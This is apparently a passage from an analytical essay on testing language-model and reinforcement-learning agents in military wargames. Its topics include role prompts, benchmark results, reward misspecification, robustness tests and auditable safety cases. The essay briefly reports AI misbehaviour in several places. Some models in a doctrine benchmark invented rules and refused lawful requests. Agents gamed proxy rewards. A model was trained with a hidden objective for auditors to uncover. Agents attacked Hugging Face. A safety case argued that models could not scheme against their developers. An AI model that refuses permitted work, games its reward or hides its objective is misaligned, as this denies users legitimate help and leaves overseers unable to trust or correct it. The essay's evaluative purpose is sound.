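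The models also weighted the forecasts differently. After adjusting for the narrower spread of scores, Chupilkin found that the effect of a high chance of success fell by about 30% and the effect of domestic support by half, while the effect of civilian casualties did not change significantly. The leader's aim was the same in both versions, but the war's chance of achieving it now had less effect on the scores. A sponsor who saw only the lower average might conclude that the models had become better at assessing the harm a war would cause.

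### Gaps, scripts and history

If the description of a state is vague, the model has to fill the gaps, and it may do so with the most conventional diplomacy in its training text. The Arctic environment conference looks like an example. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) found a similar tendency in six newer models. The models received country profiles and the same briefing as groups of students in four crisis exercises. They explained about a third of their choices mainly in terms of stability and de-escalation, and they seldom reasoned as an adversary would, even though every model had to choose for Russia and China as well as for Western governments.

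The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Part of the drop may be because the models had to choose for both rounds in a single answer under the published prompt, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Agreement was lowest in the Arctic exercise. The students were not real governments, so low agreement doesn't prove that the models were wrong about the countries.

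More detail reduces this problem but can turn the profile into a script. Wolfe recommends adding triggers, such as a perceived humiliation that sharply raises Russia's tolerance for risk. This may well make the profile more realistic, but if Russia then lashed out after a humiliation in the game, the sponsor would learn only that the model had followed its instructions. The same concern applies to the "hawk" leaders in the Snow Globe experiment, who had permission to start a war to secure the national interest.

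A role description can also outweigh the incentives in a game. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested small language models in the roles of an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of the scenarios, each player's payoffs favoured a polluting outcome. With role descriptions, the models almost never reached that outcome, even when they could read the full table of payoffs. With the table but no role descriptions, two of the four models reached it in 65% to 90% of games. A game counted as reaching it only if all four players followed their payoffs, so one activist who campaigned in character was enough to prevent it. The experiment is about environmental policy, but a defence ministry that always demands more force could have the same effect in a crisis game.

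A paragraph of legal background can change how a model plays. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level. A designer who includes such a paragraph because a government respects the law may also be telling the model to be peaceful in general.

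Naming a real country in a prompt introduces a history that the designer did not write. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, changing only the name of the state changed how often models chose nuclear options. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary of an earlier benchmark by many of the same researchers, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. Neither benchmark can show whether the models were reasoning from a state's interests or repeating what people have written about it.

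Invented countries avoid some of this, but they also remove knowledge that a player might need. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) gave the nations in Rivera's game new descriptions, but it also changed the scenarios, actions and models, so the effect of the descriptions is hard to isolate. Extra information probably helps a model play a real leader. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models can be steered more effectively when they play politicians who are likely to appear in their training data, though the models still leaned towards the centre-left. According to *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025), an earlier team closely imitated individuals only by using two-hour interviews, which foreign leaders are unlikely to grant for this purpose.

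### Replacing human players

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as a specialist does. In this kind of game, players propose moves and argue about what should happen. Cohen's best argument is that replacing the players with a model removes what professional designers want to study, which is how people reach decisions. The final result may be the least informative part of the game. Players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and prefer some colleagues to others, and real officials do the same in a war.

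The "farcical harmony" in Lamparth's simulated teams supports this. Cohen's other arguments are weaker. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good reason to restrict what an agent can access, but it gives a designer little evidence about whether a model can argue Russia's case in a seminar. A designer can also give a model a poor memory by deleting parts of the record before each turn, although nobody knows which parts a tired minister would forget.

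Proponents of using language models in wargames start with the cost of current games. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes today's wargames as central to strategy but expensive and opaque. Wolfe adds that human red teams depend on a few available experts and share their biases. A human player's idea of Russia is also only a guess, and a sponsor can usually afford to run the game only once. A model can play the same crisis a hundred times, with a different account of Russia's aims each time, so analysts can see which assumptions change the outcome. NSI ran only one game, so it did not make this comparison.

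Other projects often cited as progress in the same direction test different tasks. Johns Hopkins APL reports that a language model successfully replaced the analyst who writes plans for a military simulation and examines the results. This is useful but does not require the model to simulate a foreign government's thinking. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a November 2025 experiment on how people and AI can work together in a wargame.

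Cohen's main objection also has less force when humans still play the roles being studied. In the Arctic game, the disagreements came from 15 real officers, and the model only put pressure on them. A believable opponent may be enough for a sponsor who wants to see how an alliance argues, but learning what Moscow would do requires an accurate one, and the Arctic game provides no evidence that the model was accurate.

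The best recent evidence for proponents is *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), in which Zhu, Hu and colleagues repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of people. One tested whether describing a choice in terms of lives lost, instead of lives saved, makes people take more risks. When the model was given profiles based on human participants' survey answers, the same two of the three treatments affected its individual answers as had affected individual people. Without profiles, the third treatment also affected the model's answers, though it had shown no effect on people. In simulated groups, the effect went in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons.

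The profiles did not help the model predict who would react most strongly. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a personal characteristic and a treatment. In the human data, the characteristic made a significant difference to how people responded in six of them. The model missed all six and predicted eleven others that the human data did not show. A wargame designer who wants to know how a particular leader differs from an average one needs this kind of prediction. Zhu and colleagues recommend using models to choose which experiments to run with people. When they added the model's predictions to a quarter of the human data, the average error fell only from about 0.086 to 0.085.

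## Testing whether an agent serves the intended objective

A reward function or a page of instructions can fail to capture a government's aims, so evaluators have to check whether the finished agent serves those aims. Neither the training reward nor the win rate can settle this. A high training reward shows that the agent is good at raising the proxy, but the proxy may not match the government's aims. The win rate has the same problem, since it measures how often the agent meets the wargame's victory condition, which may also be a poor proxy.

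An agent can win often without being rewarded for winning. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained three agents to defend a stretch of coast in Command: Modern Operations. The first was rewarded for moving, attacking and winning. The second received only a "curiosity" reward, which grows when a separate neural network fails to predict what happens in the game. The third received both. Over 500 test games, the third agent won 85%, the second about 71% and the first about 67%. Someone who saw only the second agent's win rate would naturally assume that it had been rewarded for holding the coast.

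### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Each test in the table changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, which limits the possible causes of a bad result.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome kept out of training | The measure of success | Agent, opponent, map | High score, poor outcome |
| Behaviour counts | What the tester records | Agent, opponent, map | Forbidden acts, unexplained timeouts |
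| New opponent | The enemy's plan | Agent, map, forces | Win rate collapses |
| New map | Terrain or starting positions | Agent, enemy's rules | Agent repeats moves that no longer make sense |
| Disturbed information | What the agent sees | The real positions | Small errors cause very different orders |
| New reward weight | One weight, then retraining | Everything else | The preferred plan reverses |
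| Repeated training | The random seed | Reward and settings | Runs learn different plans |
| Expert review | Who judges | The finished games | Experts think the winner failed |

In the invented border war, a designer might score blue's agent on territory and losses during training, then continue each finished game for twenty more turns to see whether red kept its promise to withdraw and whether red's ally joined the fighting. The results of those extra turns are informative only if nobody uses them to train or choose agents. If the designer trains twenty agents and keeps the one with the best results, those results will be partly luck, and the designer will need to test that agent on new games.

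Behaviour counts can mislead on their own. An agent that never breaks a rule may never do anything, and a long run of timeouts can come from deterrence or incompetence, which is why MiniHedgemony's stability test could not explain why its agents were passive. Language models raise a similar problem. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, reports that models were better at spotting a constraint than at deciding how to respond. Some invented rules, and others refused lawful requests. A model that refused everything would never commit a forbidden act, so the tester also has to count completed missions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* measures legal and moral risks in targeting over many turns, on the grounds that single questions miss risks that build up during a game.

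Watching an agent play can reveal behavior that its total reward doesn't show. Dabholkar and colleagues had hoped that Blue would defend on the Fort Irwin map, where territory earned no points. The trained agent earned a consistently high reward, but they report that in normal play it aggressively pursued and eliminated Red's units. An officer who knew only the reward and the designers' intention might have believed that the agent had learned to defend.

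Retraining with a different reward weight can reveal a reward term that works against the intended objective. In the coastal scenario, Red earned 5 points for each attack and a victory bonus of 100 points plus 1 for each step left unused out of 10,800. Each step of delay reduced a single unit's bonus by 1 point, while each extra attack earned it 5, so a unit with ammunition left could score more by prolonging the battle. Retraining with the attack reward set to zero would show whether this incentive affected Red's play.

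Repeated training matters because luck early in a run can lead an agent to a different plan. A few good runs don't rule out a high failure rate. If 45% of training runs produced an agent that failed the government's purpose, five runs would still all turn out well about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Red Force Response

Chance and colleagues' agents are part of Red Force Response, a prototype planning tool that the consultancy Frazer-Nash built for a UK defence research project. A Blue commander enters a plan, and the tool trains a Red force to defeat it. The tool's best-known result comes from a second scenario, in a simpler simulator. Blue's armour advances on two bridges, protected by surface-to-air missiles, and Red has to stop it with aircraft and a small supporting force. After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of its test games against a Blue force that Chance and colleagues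 describe as superior, while a plan written by a person won 27%.

The test used 200 games, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 87% to 95% for the true win rate. That is a fairly precise estimate, but only of how often this Red agent beats this Blue force on this map.

Red, the learning agent, depended on a satellite whose ground station Blue's strike aircraft tried to destroy. Maps of the agent's movements showed its fighters gathering in the south-west, where they shot those aircraft down. Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect the station. That may be true, but an agent that had learned only to send fighters south-west would produce the same maps. A tester could distinguish between the two by moving the station to the north, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing where the fighters go.

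The 91% also doesn't account for Red's losses in those victories. Red earned 1 point for each Blue unit destroyed. It earned another point for destroying all the armour, but this went only to units still alive at the end. A small penalty for each step encouraged it to hurry. Red received no direct penalty for losing an aircraft, and Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real Red commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable.

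A fixed opponent is still a sensible choice for this tool. Its users want to know whether anything can beat the plan they have written, and a Red plan that does is a useful warning even if it would fail against every other Blue force. But 91% should not be read as the chance that a real enemy would win, because the figure applies only to the current plan, which Blue's commander would presumably change after seeing the result.

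### When Blue changes its plan

In *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Ballard (2022) tried to measure how well a trained Red team fights when Blue departs from the policy Red trained against. Blue first learned to defeat a stationary Red team. Ballard then froze Blue's policy and trained Red against it. Finally, the two teams fought 100 battles in which Blue's units ignored their policy and moved at random either 25% or 75% of the time. Red won a battle only by destroying every Blue unit.

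Ballard repeated this 304 times with different map sizes, team sizes and training settings, using three learning algorithms. VPG is the simplest, while PPO and TRPO limit how far the policy can change in one update.

| Algorithm | Training runs | Red's average win rate | Runs in which Red never won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 120 | 41% | 49% |
| PPO | 92 | 30% | 62% |
| VPG | 92 | 22% | 70% |

These rates are far below 91%, but they don't show how much worse Red did when Blue changed, because Ballard reports no win rates against the unchanged Blue team. Red trained for a fixed period, whether or not it had learned to win, so many of the teams that never won may have been weak before Blue changed. Team size mattered far more than Blue's behaviour. In Ballard's overall statistical model, Red won about 63% of battles against two Blue units and almost none against five.

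Ballard concludes that Red was fairly resistant to changes in Blue's strategy, except when trained with PPO, where more random movement by Blue had a large negative effect. The exception is doubtful. The PPO runs covered 46 combinations of settings, and the fitted model had 46 coefficients, enough to match every combination's average result exactly. The model predicts that raising Blue's random movement from 25% to 75% would cut Red's win rate by about 146 percentage points, which is impossible. The simple correlation between Blue's random movement and Red's win rate was close to zero.

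The general conclusion is also uncertain, because random moves probably make Blue worse at fighting. Red could keep its win rate against this weaker opponent and still be unable to handle a cleverer one. A stronger test would play the same Red agent against the original Blue, then against a Blue team trained specifically to beat Red. The drop in Red's win rate would measure how easily an enemy could exploit Red's habits.

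### Disturbed information

A commander's information about a battle is never quite right, and an enemy may tamper with it. Dabholkar and colleagues tested how much such errors affect the US Army's experimental command agents, including one trained on TigerClaw's rewards for crossing the river bed and winning fights. They kept the trained agent, the map and Red's behaviour the same, and made small changes to the agent's observations, calculated to mislead it.

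Even slight disturbances sharply reduced the agent's reward in most cases. Blue's units shuffled back and forth or marched to parts of the map where there was no enemy. On the Fort Irwin map, they retreated from Red's advance. The disturbances simulated an attacker who knew the agent's neural network in full, so ordinary sensor errors of the same size would probably do less damage.

Partly trained agents resisted the disturbances better than fully trained ones, but they also played worse even without them. Small changes in what they saw hardly altered their orders. An agent that ignored the battlefield would be perfectly robust by this measure, so a tester has to report robustness and ordinary performance together.

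The closest equivalent for language models is a test with missing reports. *WARBENCH* (2026) hid parts of 136 military scenarios and scored the models' decisions from 0 to 1. One model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in a single step when the hidden share rose to 60%. Models tended to simplify the situation when they should have become more cautious. A planner would want an agent to notice when it no longer knows enough to attack, and a win rate from games with complete information cannot show whether it does.

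### Testing the score and the reviewers

Software can detect some reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors. One learns the usual ratio between the proxy reward and the true reward, then flags episodes that depart from it. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards drops well below its expected level. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from video games, simulated robots and simple navigation tasks. According to those labels, the detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases.

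The second figure depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 20% of the labelled episodes involved hacking. The detectors would then have wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the rest. At the same error rates, if only 20 games in 1,000 involved hacking, the detectors would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 55 others, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged games would involve hacking.

Both detectors need the true objective as a number, which is the larger obstacle for a wargame. Shihab and colleagues asked five experts to agree on a true objective for each task over three rounds, and for a simulated robot it included energy efficiency. For a wargame, a panel of officers and diplomats would have to agree on how much it is worth to keep red's ally out of the war. A designer who could calculate the true objective for every game could train the agent on it directly. The detectors make more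 sense when the true objective can be measured but takes too much work to measure for every game. For instance, human judges might score 200 finished games, but could never score the 17,587 that Red Force Response played in training.

A designer can also test the score itself without training an agent. One test is to change something that should not matter and see whether the score moves. The score in Atlatl would fail this test, because adding a second city that nobody went near halved the value of the first. Another test is to change something that should matter, such as by adding the ally's entry into the war to the record of a finished game while leaving the fighting as it was. If the score stays the same, an agent could raise it while causing the wider war that the government wanted to avoid. These tests require people who understand the operation to decide which changes matter, and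 a simulator that can represent those changes.

Expert reviewers need testing too, since a panel can agree and still be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a language model to have a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A wargame office could run a similar test on a combat agent, for example by secretly doubling the reward for holding cities during training and then asking reviewers to identify the agent's objective from recorded games. If they can't find the planted objective, their approval of an ordinary agent is weak evidence that it serves the intended one.

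### A thousand runs of one model

Language models make repetition cheap, and a large number of runs can look like strong evidence. Suppose a model chooses war in a share p of n runs, and the analyst wants to know how often real officials would do so. The typical squared error is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where the bias is the difference between the model's long-run rate and the officials' rate. If the model chooses war 40% of the time and officials would do so 5% of the time, the bias is 35 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is 35.03 points. A million runs would bring it down to 35.00.

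Nobody knows how often the officials would launch, but the differences between models show how large the bias could be. When Alpha was already winning, five of the models in Touchent's English test launched 0%, 7%, 40%, 53% and 100% of the time. Running any one of them a thousand times would give a margin of error of about 3 points or less, but at least three of the five must be far from any given government's rate.

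Using more models helps, but less than one would expect from the numbers. Chupilkin points out that even a panel of twenty is not a random sample of language models, so its margins of error don't apply to models outside the panel. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes. Comparing the models with human experts can reveal some of these mistakes, if the experts resemble the officials in question.

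The setting of a test can bias every run in the same way. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The game setting made the experiment possible, but it also means the launch rates describe moves in a game. An essay in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that contests played only by language models are useful for studying the models but reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. This claim is too strong if the aim is to find plans worth showing to human players, but it is a fair objection to treating a launch rate as a forecast.

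### An auditable safety case

Riedl and Matlin argued in 2026 for an auditable safety case, a standard that would bring these tests together. A safety case is a written argument, open to checking, that the risks of using a system are acceptably low. It begins with a claim narrow enough to test, such as "staff can use this agent to look for weaknesses in the plan to take the two bridges", rather than "the agent is safe for planning". It then breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as that the missile model is accurate enough, and gives evidence for each.

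An auditor must first confirm that the evidence is genuine. When Adl and Williams checked the archive of their Greenland game, they could confirm only 2,185 of its 3,615 games as real calls to a language model. Another 1,160 came from a stand-in program used for testing, and 270 were uncertain. They could discover this only because the records included response times, costs and the length of each answer. All the confirmed games were in English, so Adl and Williams treat their Danish and Chinese results as exploratory. Another useful precaution, described in *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), is to store a digital fingerprint of the players' briefing with every event, so that any later change to the instructions can be detected.

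Good records also help explain failures. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) argues for logging what an agent believed as well as what it did. If Red's agent bombs an empty field, such a log could show whether it had bad information or ignored good information, and those faults need different fixes.

It is doubtful that ordinary wargame teams could meet the standard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its models could not scheme against their developers, and found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unanswered objections. If a leading AI company struggles to write a sound case, a small office with a deadline will find it harder. But the review itself was manageable for two people, who each took a branch of the argument, looked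 for objections, and then criticised each other's work.

A sensible compromise would be to match the amount of testing to the agent's use. A classroom exercise might need only accurate logs and a few games against a new opponent, while an agent that influences a real war plan should undergo all the tests in the table. Even then, the conclusion would rest partly on judgement, because auditors cannot check a simulation against a war that has not happened.

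### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has arranged to test an AI agent against human players, who are a harder test than a scripted opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online contest against an agent from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Active and reserve service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. The games use the professional edition of Command, and a language model helps players review their decisions afterwards. Marine Corps University scheduled the tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared by 5 December.

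According to the Marine Corps, the agent does not follow a script but adjusts its strategy as a game unfolds. Human opponents would test this claim better than Pass-Agg or Ballard's randomised Blue team, because people deliberately look for weaknesses and can tell each other what they find. If the agent kept winning against experienced players who had studied its earlier games, that would be good evidence that it had not just memorised how to beat one opponent.

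An agent could meet the tournament's victory conditions without serving the intended objective. For example, a carrier group that wins by sinking everything in range might have started the wider war its government feared. The agent could also win through speed, because Command accepts orders as often as once a second and a person directing a drone swarm can't keep up that pace for hours. Limiting both sides to the same number of orders would help separate good strategy from speed.

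A loss by the agent would also need interpretation, since the player might have found a gap in the simulator's rules rather than a better way to fight. Recordings of the games would help reviewers tell the two apart. The trend in the agent's win rate could be more useful than the final total. Over four months, one player could discover a recurring mistake in the agent's play and others could learn to exploit it. If the developers leave the agent unchanged, a steady decline would therefore suggest that its early wins depended on surprise.
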